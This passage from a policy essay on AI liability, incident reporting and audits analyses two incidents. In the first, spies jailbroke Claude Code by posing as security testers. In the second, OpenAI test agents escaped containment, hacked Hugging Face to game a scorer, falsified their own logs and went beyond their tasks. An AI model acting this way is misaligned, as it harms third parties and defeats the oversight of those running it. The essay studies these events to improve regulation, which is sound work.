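Other proposals are broader. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court when one harms them, according to *Durbin, Hawley, Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Parents whose children were harmed after using chatbots testified in support. A product can be defective without anyone misusing it, so such a suit could also cover an agent that acted against its developer's wishes. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat released a draft on 7 October 2026 that would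 make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers.

Product law is harder to apply to AI systems that a company uses only internally, because it developed for things that companies sell. A court might not regard a research prototype that never left the laboratory as a product. The Hawley-Murphy bill looks better suited to internal use because a developer that runs its own agent in training could count as the agent's operator, though this would depend largely on how the final text defines an operator.

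The focus on hacking leaves other gaps. An agent that uses a valid password to delete its employer's database, or quietly copies files it had permission to read, may not have hacked anything. Both actions could be early signs of a serious problem, but if they cause no damage that the hacking law recognises, the company is not liable under this bill.

Companies may also try to pass on the cost. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) says that one large AI provider now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its system's mistakes. Such a clause can settle which of the two companies pays, but it doesn't normally bind a victim who never signed the contract, and a company can't use a contract to escape its own criminal guilt. The clause could still weaken the incentive created by civil liability, because the developer might recover from a customer what it has paid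 to a victim, and the customer is usually much less able to make the model safer.

A more basic limit is that a company can lose only what it has. If a developer is worth $10 billion, causing $100 billion of damage costs it no more than causing $10 billion, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. The October panel discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Insurers might require safeguards before offering cover, which would put some pressure on developers before an accident happens. But liability still requires a working court and a victim able to sue afterwards, and in strict loss of control there might be neither.

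## Two real incidents tested against every remedy

Two cyberattacks, in September 2025 and July 2026, provide real tests of the five remedies. AI agents did most of the hacking in both, but spies directed the first attack and nobody directed the second.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

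People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it, using stolen passwords, and choosing which data to take. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while its operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. Claude also fabricated some results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output.

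The group was using a commercial product with its normal safeguards. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests, but the operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive testing and by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. The attribution and the estimate of Claude's share of the work are Anthropic's own, and the company could see only what the group did with Claude.

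### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The second attack began inside OpenAI, during the ExploitGym tests of hacking ability. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside review by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

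Several facts matter for judging whether a law would have applied:

- There was no outside customer. OpenAI was testing its own models.
- A research prototype did most of the hacking. Only a few OpenAI staff used it, and the company never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.
- The production filters were off, as were the standing instructions that customers' agents receive. OpenAI relied on an isolated test environment and security monitoring.
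- No person intended the attack. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but only the targets in the test.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their methods. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

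OpenAI had warnings well before this. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around that time. On-call staff decided that the 27 June alert was no reason to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of a shared software service. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

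OpenAI also missed the attack while it was happening. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced a breach, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack, and announced the finding the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, which is hard to dispute.

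### How the five remedies would have done

The table assumes that the law already required each remedy and that the companies complied.

| Remedy | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Content label | *Apply?* Yes, to Claude's text. *Help?* No. The operators knew that an AI had written it, and computers run commands with or without a label. | *Apply?* No, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. *Help?* Slightly, if a watermark had identified OpenAI sooner. |
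| Output filter | *Apply?* Yes. *Help?* Partly. The operators disguised their requests, but a filter could still slow them down. | *Apply?* No, if the duty covers only customers. *Help?* Perhaps, as an alarm, though authorised hacking would have set it off too. |
| Customer identity check | *Apply?* Yes. *Help?* A little. A state can provide convincing documents and front companies. | *Apply?* No, because OpenAI had no customer to check. *Help?* No. At Hugging Face, the agents used real people's accounts. |
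| Use-based penalty | *Apply?* Yes. *Help?* Very little, because the offenders were probably out of reach. | *Apply?* No, because no person intended the attack. *Help?* No. |
| Deepfake crime | *Apply?* No. *Help?* No. | *Apply?* No. *Help?* No. |

The misuse remedies do only modestly well even in the misuse case. A filter that checks one exchange at a time is weak against someone who divides an attack into innocent-looking pieces. The pattern over many sessions was easier to recognise, and it led Anthropic to the group. Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers afterwards, so it evidently thought the old ones were missing too much.

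Identity checks would have helped most after the sale, when Anthropic watched what the group did and closed its accounts. Verifying names at the start would mainly have made it harder for banned operators to return. Penalties would have done less. Hacking is already a crime, and a longer sentence would make almost no difference because a government that sponsors hackers is unlikely to hand them over.

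A state's intelligence service is among the hardest misusers to stop, so the first column understates how well these remedies can work against ordinary criminals. Two cases also can't show how often either kind of attack happens.

In the July incident, a watermark might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an AI agent system had attacked it, but not whose. The link became clear on 20 July, when both companies' investigations turned up the same credentials and the address of an OpenAI server. Finding the link earlier would have been useful because agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. But no labelling law requires a company to watermark a research prototype, and much of what the agents left behind was code, which is harder to watermark.

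Identity checks when users opened their Hugging Face accounts would not have helped either, because an agent found 14 users' credentials already exposed on the internet.

A developer may still be answerable when no user is guilty. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states told the company to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. These inquiries concern how the company ran its tests, so any penalty would be a form of developer liability.

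The two attacks also give some support to Ngo's view that both risks need the same monitoring. In each case, watching the agents' actions over time was a better way to find the attack than judging single requests. To stop the agents, Anthropic could cut off the spies by banning their accounts, but OpenAI had to end the tests, rebuild part of its network and lock away the weights of the prototype and related models. It stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, five days after making the connection.

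### Incident reporting and the gap in Article 55

An incident-reporting duty that starts only at release can miss loss of control, and the European one may have this weakness.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable models. The European Commission lists the providers' main duties as assessing and reducing systemic risks, evaluating the models, reporting serious incidents and ensuring adequate cybersecurity. Providers report incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Next Web identified a possible gap, since the duties begin once a company places a model on the market and OpenAI never did so with the prototype.

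The Act's wording largely supports this reading. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market. A prototype that never reaches the market could therefore stay outside the definition indefinitely.

The Commission could still argue that Article 55's duties already covered the prototype, if it came from the same training run as a model OpenAI sells. Article 55 requires providers to address risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and includes anything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't say whether they share a run. A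 company that trained a prototype separately and never sold it would have a better claim to be exempt.

The regulator has a stronger case because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. If Sol was already on the European market, OpenAI had to report a serious incident involving it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI's duty to report would have been much more doubtful, although most of the damage would have been the same.

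OpenAI informed the Commission before the incident became public. So did Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the AI Office had no power to enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. By mid-October it was investigating both companies over the hacks, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches that far, so the gap is plausible but not legally settled.

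Another gap may matter more for prevention. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in an unintended way without concrete consequences. The agents' internet access in May seems to fit that description. If the five-day deadline for a breach ran from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, the report would have been due on 25 July, 12 days after the attack ended.

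Companies may also disagree with regulators about which incidents are serious. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about an incident known as "RubyGems", and that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. Yet OpenAI did file a formal report about the German wiki, where nobody had shown any measurable harm.

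California's SB 53 covers internal use, so it avoids the market problem, but its reporting duty also has a high threshold. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably have thought that what it saw in May met neither test.

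A duty to report near misses would have been more useful in this case. A serious-incident report to the AI Office must explain the chain of events and its root cause, including any safeguards that failed, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If OpenAI had been required to investigate the May episode that thoroughly, it might have learned then that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, a finding it reported in August.

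### Audits, security duties and orders to stop

An audit limited to OpenAI's products would have missed the prototype. An audit of its research environment in June might have uncovered the problem, because an outside auditor could have asked how agents reached the internet in May. The auditor could also have asked whether the tests were working. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

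Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. We can compare how likely each kind of task was to come up there:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Tasks that no model had solved were about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as tasks that at least one model had solved. This would have given an auditor an obvious place to start, though it doesn't prove that all 198 were impossible.

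The review by Wijk and colleagues shows how much outsiders can learn and how much they depend on the company. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, so many that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could examine. The earlier training incidents, the attack on OpenAI's own network and the planned fixes were outside the review's scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the reviewers say this removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

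They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that, when deciding on edits, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents went against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

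Security duties would also have to cover internal testing. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for a model and its physical infrastructure, which sounds mostly like protection from thieves. In July the threat came from the models themselves. Many of the same precautions apply to both threats, such as limiting each program's access and never relying on a single barrier. OpenAI had given many test runs the same login to a shared service and strengthened the separation between them only after things had gone wrong. But a developer could protect its weights well and still let a model reach other people's computers, so a law should require containment explicitly.

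A power to order a halt would have been useful only if the regulator had received a report of the June alert and had the expertise to disagree with OpenAI's own staff. The staff could have stopped the test in June and decided not to.

The best opportunity to stop the July attack came between 5 and 7 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of a shared service but had not yet resumed its cyber tests. A law requiring outside approval before restarting tests after such a compromise might have prevented the attack. The rule would delay some harmless work, so it would need to be limited to serious breaches like this one.

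The AI Act contains no such rule. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But withdrawal has no effect on a model that was never on the market, and it is unclear whether the Commission's power to require other measures covers a prototype. Some bills introduced after the attack would give American authorities more power over such systems.

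### Misalignment or poor security?

Commentators disagree about whether the July incident is evidence of misalignment. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that OpenAI described a failure of its own controls in a way that advertised its models' capabilities. She blames the company for disabling safeguards and misconfiguring its containment. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits similarly called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns against extinction risk from AI, thought the incident showed the threat from superintelligent AI and renewed his call for an international ban on developing it.

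Klonick wrote in July, and evidence published in August suggests that poor security is only part of the explanation. Weak containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried so persistently. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions and succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI itself calls the behaviour misaligned. It found that agents increasingly probed their environment during one of the prototype's training runs, which sometimes rewarded them for it.

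The July behaviour still depended heavily on conditions that OpenAI had chosen. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its customer instructions, together with the software it runs around customers' agents, could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely. The behaviour is also evidence of a narrow kind of misalignment, since the agents broke rules to pass a test rather than to seek power for its own sake.

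The harm was limited too. Hugging Face stopped the activity on its servers, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Luck may have played a part, because many of the agents stopped early on 12 July and the outside reviewers don't know why.

Klonick's proposals don't depend on settling the dispute. She recommends mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of containment and testing, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal tests. She also points out that most existing and proposed AI rules don't apply to internal use, where this breach began.

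The dispute affects what an auditor should examine. If poor security were the whole cause, checking the test environment would be enough. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, the auditor would also need to examine training, including whether it rewards cheating and what agents do when their tasks are impossible.

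## How a narrow law could displace a broad one, or help it pass

Audits of how developers train and test their own models would need a broad law. A legislature that has just passed a narrow law against misuse may be less willing to pass a broad one, or more willing if the narrow law has brought it expert staff and allies. Theories of lawmaking could support either expectation, and most of the experiments on this question come from climate policy.

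### Measuring the effect

Crowding out is a fall in the chance of a broad law because a narrow one passed:

crowding out = P(broad law if no narrow law passes) − P(broad law if one does)

P stands for probability. Suppose a legislature has a 30% chance of requiring audits within five years if it passes no deepfake law, and a 24% chance if it passes one. Crowding out is 30 − 24, or six percentage points. If the chance with the deepfake law were 36% instead, the result would be −6 points. A negative result means the deepfake law made audits more likely, which is called crowding in.

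Whether a narrow law displaces a broad one or helps it pass can depend on the period considered. A narrow law might take up committee time and so make audits less likely this year, but make them more likely within ten years by creating an agency that later asks for them.

How much six points matters depends on the value of each law. The deepfake law is still worth passing if its benefits exceed 0.06 times those of audits, so audits would have to be about 17 times as valuable to make it not worth passing. People who think loss of control could kill millions may well accept a ratio above 17, but people who find the risk speculative won't.

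Nobody can observe the same legislature both with and without the narrow law, and comparing different legislatures can give the wrong answer about the law's effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 legislatures, half might be keen on regulating AI and half reluctant.

| | 50 keen legislatures | 50 reluctant legislatures |
|---|---|---|
| Number that pass a narrow law | 40 | 10 |
| Chance of a broad law with the narrow one | 50% | 5% |
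| Chance of a broad law without it | 60% | 10% |

The narrow law reduces the chance of a broad one in both groups. But of the 50 legislatures that passed a narrow law, we should expect 20.5 to pass a broad one (40 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 41%, compared with 10 of the 50 that didn't (10 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.1), or 20%. This difference arises because keen legislatures pass more of both kinds of law, but someone who only counted laws would conclude that narrow laws roughly double the chance of broad ones.

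### How a narrow law could get in the way

Legislatures have limited time, and the public has limited interest in any problem. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major laws pass when people recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and the politics are favourable. He called the brief periods when these conditions coincide policy windows. After a deepfake scandal, a bill to punish offenders is short, popular and easy to draft. An audit law has to define who may audit what, and it needs a budget. If the window closes after the bill on offenders passes, the audit law may wait for years.

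In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave a reason to expect a long wait. They found that policy on an issue often changes little for long stretches and then a great deal in a short burst, partly because politicians can attend to only a few issues at once. In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs described how public attention also rises and falls. People are alarmed when they discover a problem and expect a quick solution, then lose interest as they realise how much they would have to give up for a real one.

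However, a narrow bill can take less time than people assume. No senator objected to the bill allowing deepfake victims to sue, so it passed with almost no floor time. And a narrow bill displaces a broad one only if lawmakers would otherwise have taken up the broad one rather than an unrelated issue, such as farm subsidies.

Legislators' attention is probably scarcer than their time. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a post from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that policymakers are increasingly aware of misuse and have started to address it, but know less about misalignment. More hearings on deepfakes could widen that gap, although a legislator who learns how image generators work may also become curious about other ways AI systems fail.

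A narrow law could also displace a broad one by making people feel that the problem has already been dealt with. A politician who voted for a deepfake law can truthfully tell voters that she has acted on AI. If that satisfies them, she gains little by fighting developers over audits. Most of the experiments test this effect.

Lawmakers also bargain. A party might support a narrow law on condition that its opponents drop a broad one, or a federal deal might include preemption, which overrides state laws. A deal can do far more damage than inattention. If it bars audits, the chance of getting them might fall from 30% to almost nothing for as long as the bar lasts. The bar would cause most of that drop, and the same narrow law would reduce the chance much less if it passed without a deal.

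Companies can try something similar without a law by promising to restrain themselves. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This evidence is among the more relevant to AI because it includes officials and the companies stood to gain from weaker support for strict regulation.

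Finally, a narrow law can shape the agency that enforces it. An agency set up to catch people who misuse AI hires investigators and measures its success by the number of cases it closes. When lawmakers later want someone to oversee how developers train their models, that agency is the obvious choice, but its staff may not know how.

### How a first law could help a second

Kingdon also noticed the opposite effect, which he called spillover. Success on one issue can open a window for a similar one, because the winning coalition wants to use its momentum and opponents have lost the argument that government should stay out. Downs pointed out that agencies and programmes created while the public is alarmed usually survive after it loses interest.

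Climate policy researchers have developed this into a theory of sequencing, the idea that an easy law can prepare the way for a harder one. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015) that governments that first supported renewable energy created companies and investors with a stake in stricter carbon limits. Michael Pahle and colleagues added in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (2018) that early policies can also make clean technology cheaper, which lowers the cost of complying with a later carbon price, and can give officials the skills to run it.

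The theory has the same problem as the example of the 100 imaginary legislatures. A government that cares about the climate is likely to subsidise solar panels and later tax carbon, even if the subsidy doesn't help bring about the tax.

The steps are easier to trace in nuclear safety. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, fallout crossed much of Europe, and the Soviet Union had not warned its neighbours. Within five months, governments had agreed on two treaties, one on early notification of accidents and one on assistance. They could move this fast largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, with technical experts, lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union as a member. Since 1957, one of its main jobs had been to check that countries did not divert nuclear material to weapons, which is a form of misuse. Its founders had also given it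 a role in safety, so it could easily take on accidents.

An earlier accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, also helped. American nuclear companies responded by setting up an institute that inspected plants and compared their performance. No treaty followed at the time, but operators around the world copied the institute's methods after Chernobyl.

Whether an AI law could help in this way depends on the expertise and interest groups it creates. A duty to filter dangerous requests requires people who can test a model's safeguards, and those people could learn to test for misalignment. A law that makes deepfakes a crime mostly gives prosecutors more experience with harassment cases. It may also lead victims to organise, and their groups could later demand that developers pay for the harm their systems cause. However, while solar companies gain directly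 from a carbon tax, it is harder to see who besides auditors would gain as directly from audits of internal AI research.

### Experiments on carbon taxes

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published the closest experimental test of whether one policy crowds out another, a set of six experiments, in 2019. They paired a carbon tax of $40 a ton with a much milder measure, a green default, in which electricity companies would put households on a renewable energy plan unless the households opted out.

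In the basic version, participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject the tax. The others could choose the tax, the default, both or neither. Later versions offered everyone both policies but varied the order.

| Participants | Support for the tax when it came alone or first | Support when the default came with it or first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 online volunteers | 70% | 55% |
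| 401 online volunteers | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online volunteers, with the tax's costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| 402 online volunteers, with the tax's costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| 409 online volunteers, order changed | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school, order changed | 76% | 59% |
| 379 online volunteers, order changed | 70% | 60% |

Three of these differences (nine, eight and ten points) are small enough that chance could explain any one of them, but chance is much less likely to explain why all seven go in the same direction. The policy school result is notable because about half of the graduates sampled had held jobs in which they influenced public policy.

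In a further test, the researchers replaced the green default with one that enrols workers in a pension plan. Support for the carbon tax was 44% with or without the pension default, so people were not just reluctant to approve two policies at once. The default reduced support for the tax only when it addressed the same problem.

Some participants also learned how little the green default would do about total emissions. Of these, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of people who saw the default first without this information. Pointing out that the tax revenue could reduce other taxes had a similar effect. Neither message significantly changed support for the default.

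If lawmakers react similarly, those who see sexual deepfakes and loss of control as one problem called "AI safety" could feel that a deepfake law is a step towards solving it, and so see less need for audits. A lawmaker who thinks of deepfakes as a form of sexual abuse has no more reason to drop audits than the participants had to drop the carbon tax because of pensions. Explaining what a misuse law leaves undone may therefore protect a broad law without reducing support for the narrow one.

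Ordinary people would notice a carbon tax on their heating bills, whereas developers would pay for AI audits. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy, and does so only when the policy's costs appear to fall on individuals rather than industry. On that evidence, voters may be less likely to withdraw support from an audit law than from a carbon tax. Developers, however, have a strong financial reason to argue that existing laws are enough.

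### Household energy saving and later tests

Another experiment suggests that a sense of progress alone can reduce support for government action. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the Japanese government urged people to save electricity. About four years later, the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed 12,000 people in Japan about a higher tax on carbon emissions. Half first completed a checklist of the energy-saving steps they had taken. The rest either only read about the campaign or received no information about it, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*.

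People who completed the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax (*Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions...*, Stanford News, 2017). Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it before. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. A checklist with a single, very easy step had no effect.

The last result is a little reassuring, since one trivial law may not convince anyone that AI is under control, though a long list of laws might. *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (Werfel, 2017), which includes further surveys and over 14,000 participants in all, suggests two explanations. The checklist seems to have made individual action look more important relative to regulation, and made energy look like a less pressing issue.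 The participants had saved the electricity years earlier, so the experiment measured the effect of reminding them. A politician who keeps mentioning a deepfake law might affect people similarly.

Other researchers have found crowding out with different methods. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Some read about the importance of individual action on energy and waste, which reduced their support for climate policy in agriculture. *Costly Distractions*, by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, attributes crowding out to people's limited attention. Policies aimed at individuals and policies aimed at the whole system can work together in principle, it argues, but they compete for that attention.

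The most direct recent challenge to that view comes from Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*. They asked 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students to rate ten climate measures each. Depending on the group, eight, five or two of the ten were things individuals could do, and the rest were government policies. In a second experiment, 624 Australian adults rated only individual measures, rated only government policies, or took a science quiz. Support for government policies did not differ significantly between groups in any sample.

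Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that national differences or details of the method may explain why they found no effect. Another possible reason is that their participants only rated measures, while participants in the 2019 experiments acted as policymakers deciding what to adopt, and Werfel's looked back at what they had already done. A legislature that has just passed a law is more like those last two groups than like people rating a list.

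*Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) pooled experiments on whether getting people to do one green thing affects what they do next. It raised their intentions to do more by 0.17 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from each other. The effect on policy support was −0.01 standard deviations, which is practically nothing.

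Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found a pooled reduction in support of 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.01 in Maki and colleagues' study. If half the public supports a policy, the first would lower support by about 12 percentage points and the second by less than half a point. The two figures measure different things, since Maki and colleagues looked at the spillover from people's own behaviour, while Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein compared one policy with another. The policy comparison is closer to the question about laws, but it rests on far fewer studies. Crowding out is therefore a real possibility, but not one to expect every time.

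### A test with AI headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related complaint by critics, that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from harm it already does, such as bias. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about immediate harms. Whatever they read, people worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

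These experiments are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that worrying more about one risk means worrying less about another. But they tested whether talk of catastrophe reduces concern about present harm, whereas a misuse law might reduce concern about catastrophe by addressing present harm. A law may also reduce worry because it looks like a solution, and the headlines people read in the experiments didn't offer one. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of a law directly, by telling some people that their legislature had just passed a deepfake law and then asking everyone about audits of AI developers.

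### From surveys to legislatures

Such an experiment would measure opinion, which is only one influence on a legislature. Surveys can show whether a feeling of progress reduces public support and whether a clear explanation restores it. Changes in support can matter when a vote is close. Kaitlin Raimi, a researcher who commented on Werfel's paper, thought the effects were small but "could be enough to sway the outcome of a close election" (quoted in climatechange.ie's *Why environmentally friendly behavior can reduce support for environmentally friendly policy*).

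But high support in a survey doesn't mean that a law will pass. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, note that most Americans told pollsters they supported a carbon tax, yet no state had adopted one. They studied two votes in Washington State, in 2016 and 2018, and estimated that the campaigns reduced support by 20 percentage points. One drop in the table of carbon tax experiments was about as large, and the rest were smaller. A well-funded campaign by AI companies against audits could easily outweigh any effect a deepfake law has on public opinion.

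Supporting a law is also different from wanting it soon. Cole, Ehret and colleagues (2022) separate the two in a study of climate policy, because governments have limited time and money and must decide what comes first. After a deepfake law passes, a voter might still favour audits but no longer care whether Congress gets to them this year. A yes-or-no survey question about audits would miss that change.

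Effects found in surveys may not last, either. Fang and Innocenti (2024), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, showed some of their 2,688 American participants videos meant to increase support for a carbon tax. Support rose at first, but the gain faded after several months. A loss of support might fade too, in which case a deepfake law would do the most damage to a broad bill that came up for a vote soon afterwards.

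Bargaining and agency staffing leave almost no trace in surveys of the public. To study those, we have to look at what governments did.

### Controls after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. Congress responded mainly with controls on people and pathogens. It barred some groups, including people with serious criminal records, from possessing certain dangerous agents. Under a 2002 law, laboratories had to register if they held any agent on a government list, and anyone with access to one needed a background check involving the FBI. Like the identity checks in AI policy, these rules limit who may have access to something dangerous.

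Although Congress passed the law because of an attack, the rules also dealt with accidents involving pathogens on the list. Registered laboratories had to meet safety standards and report accidental releases.

Meanwhile, the government spent heavily on research into defences against biological weapons, and the number of laboratories grew. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) that 1,362 laboratories at the second-highest level of biological containment were registered to handle listed agents in 2008, up from 415 in 2004. No federal agency was responsible for the risks of high-containment laboratories as a whole, and the government did not know how many there were. Laboratories that worked only with unlisted pathogens did not have to register.

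The accident rules also sometimes failed where they did apply. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a disease caused by a listed bacterium. The university did not report the infection to federal authorities until the following year.

A 2017 GAO report on the inspection programme described experts' concern that inspectors spent too much time counting vials and checking inventory records, which left less time for biological safety. Counting vials is a weak defence against theft, since a thief can take a tiny sample and grow more. The experts' concern fits the worry about agencies staffed for one kind of harm, because inspectors who are counting vials have less time to check how a laboratory kills spores before sending them elsewhere. In 2014 a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps to run the programme, failed to kill anthrax properly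 and may have exposed dozens of its own staff.

This case does not prove that a narrow law crowded out a broad one. Congress had not passed a general law on laboratory accidents before the letters, and we have no particular reason to think it was about to. Without the letters, laboratories might have had even weaker duties to report accidents. The case is better evidence of what happens inside an agency after a narrow law passes, when the same inspectors must divide their time between theft and accidents.

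### What a misuse disaster would teach

If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, governments might respond as Congress did in 2001, by restricting who can have access. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), predicts that AI companies would encourage this. They might argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had got round the model's safeguards, the companies might say that a smarter model would have noticed.

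The supplement argues that a disaster might teach people the wrong lesson. In its account, an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first and give people a chance to stop it. Any disaster that humanity survives would therefore probably involve a weaker system, and might reveal little about the supplement's main concern. The supplement compares this with the Covid pandemic. Nobody has settled whether a laboratory leak started it, but the possibility alone seemed a strong reason to ban the riskiest virus research. Yet as of August 2025, such research continued largely unhindered around the world.

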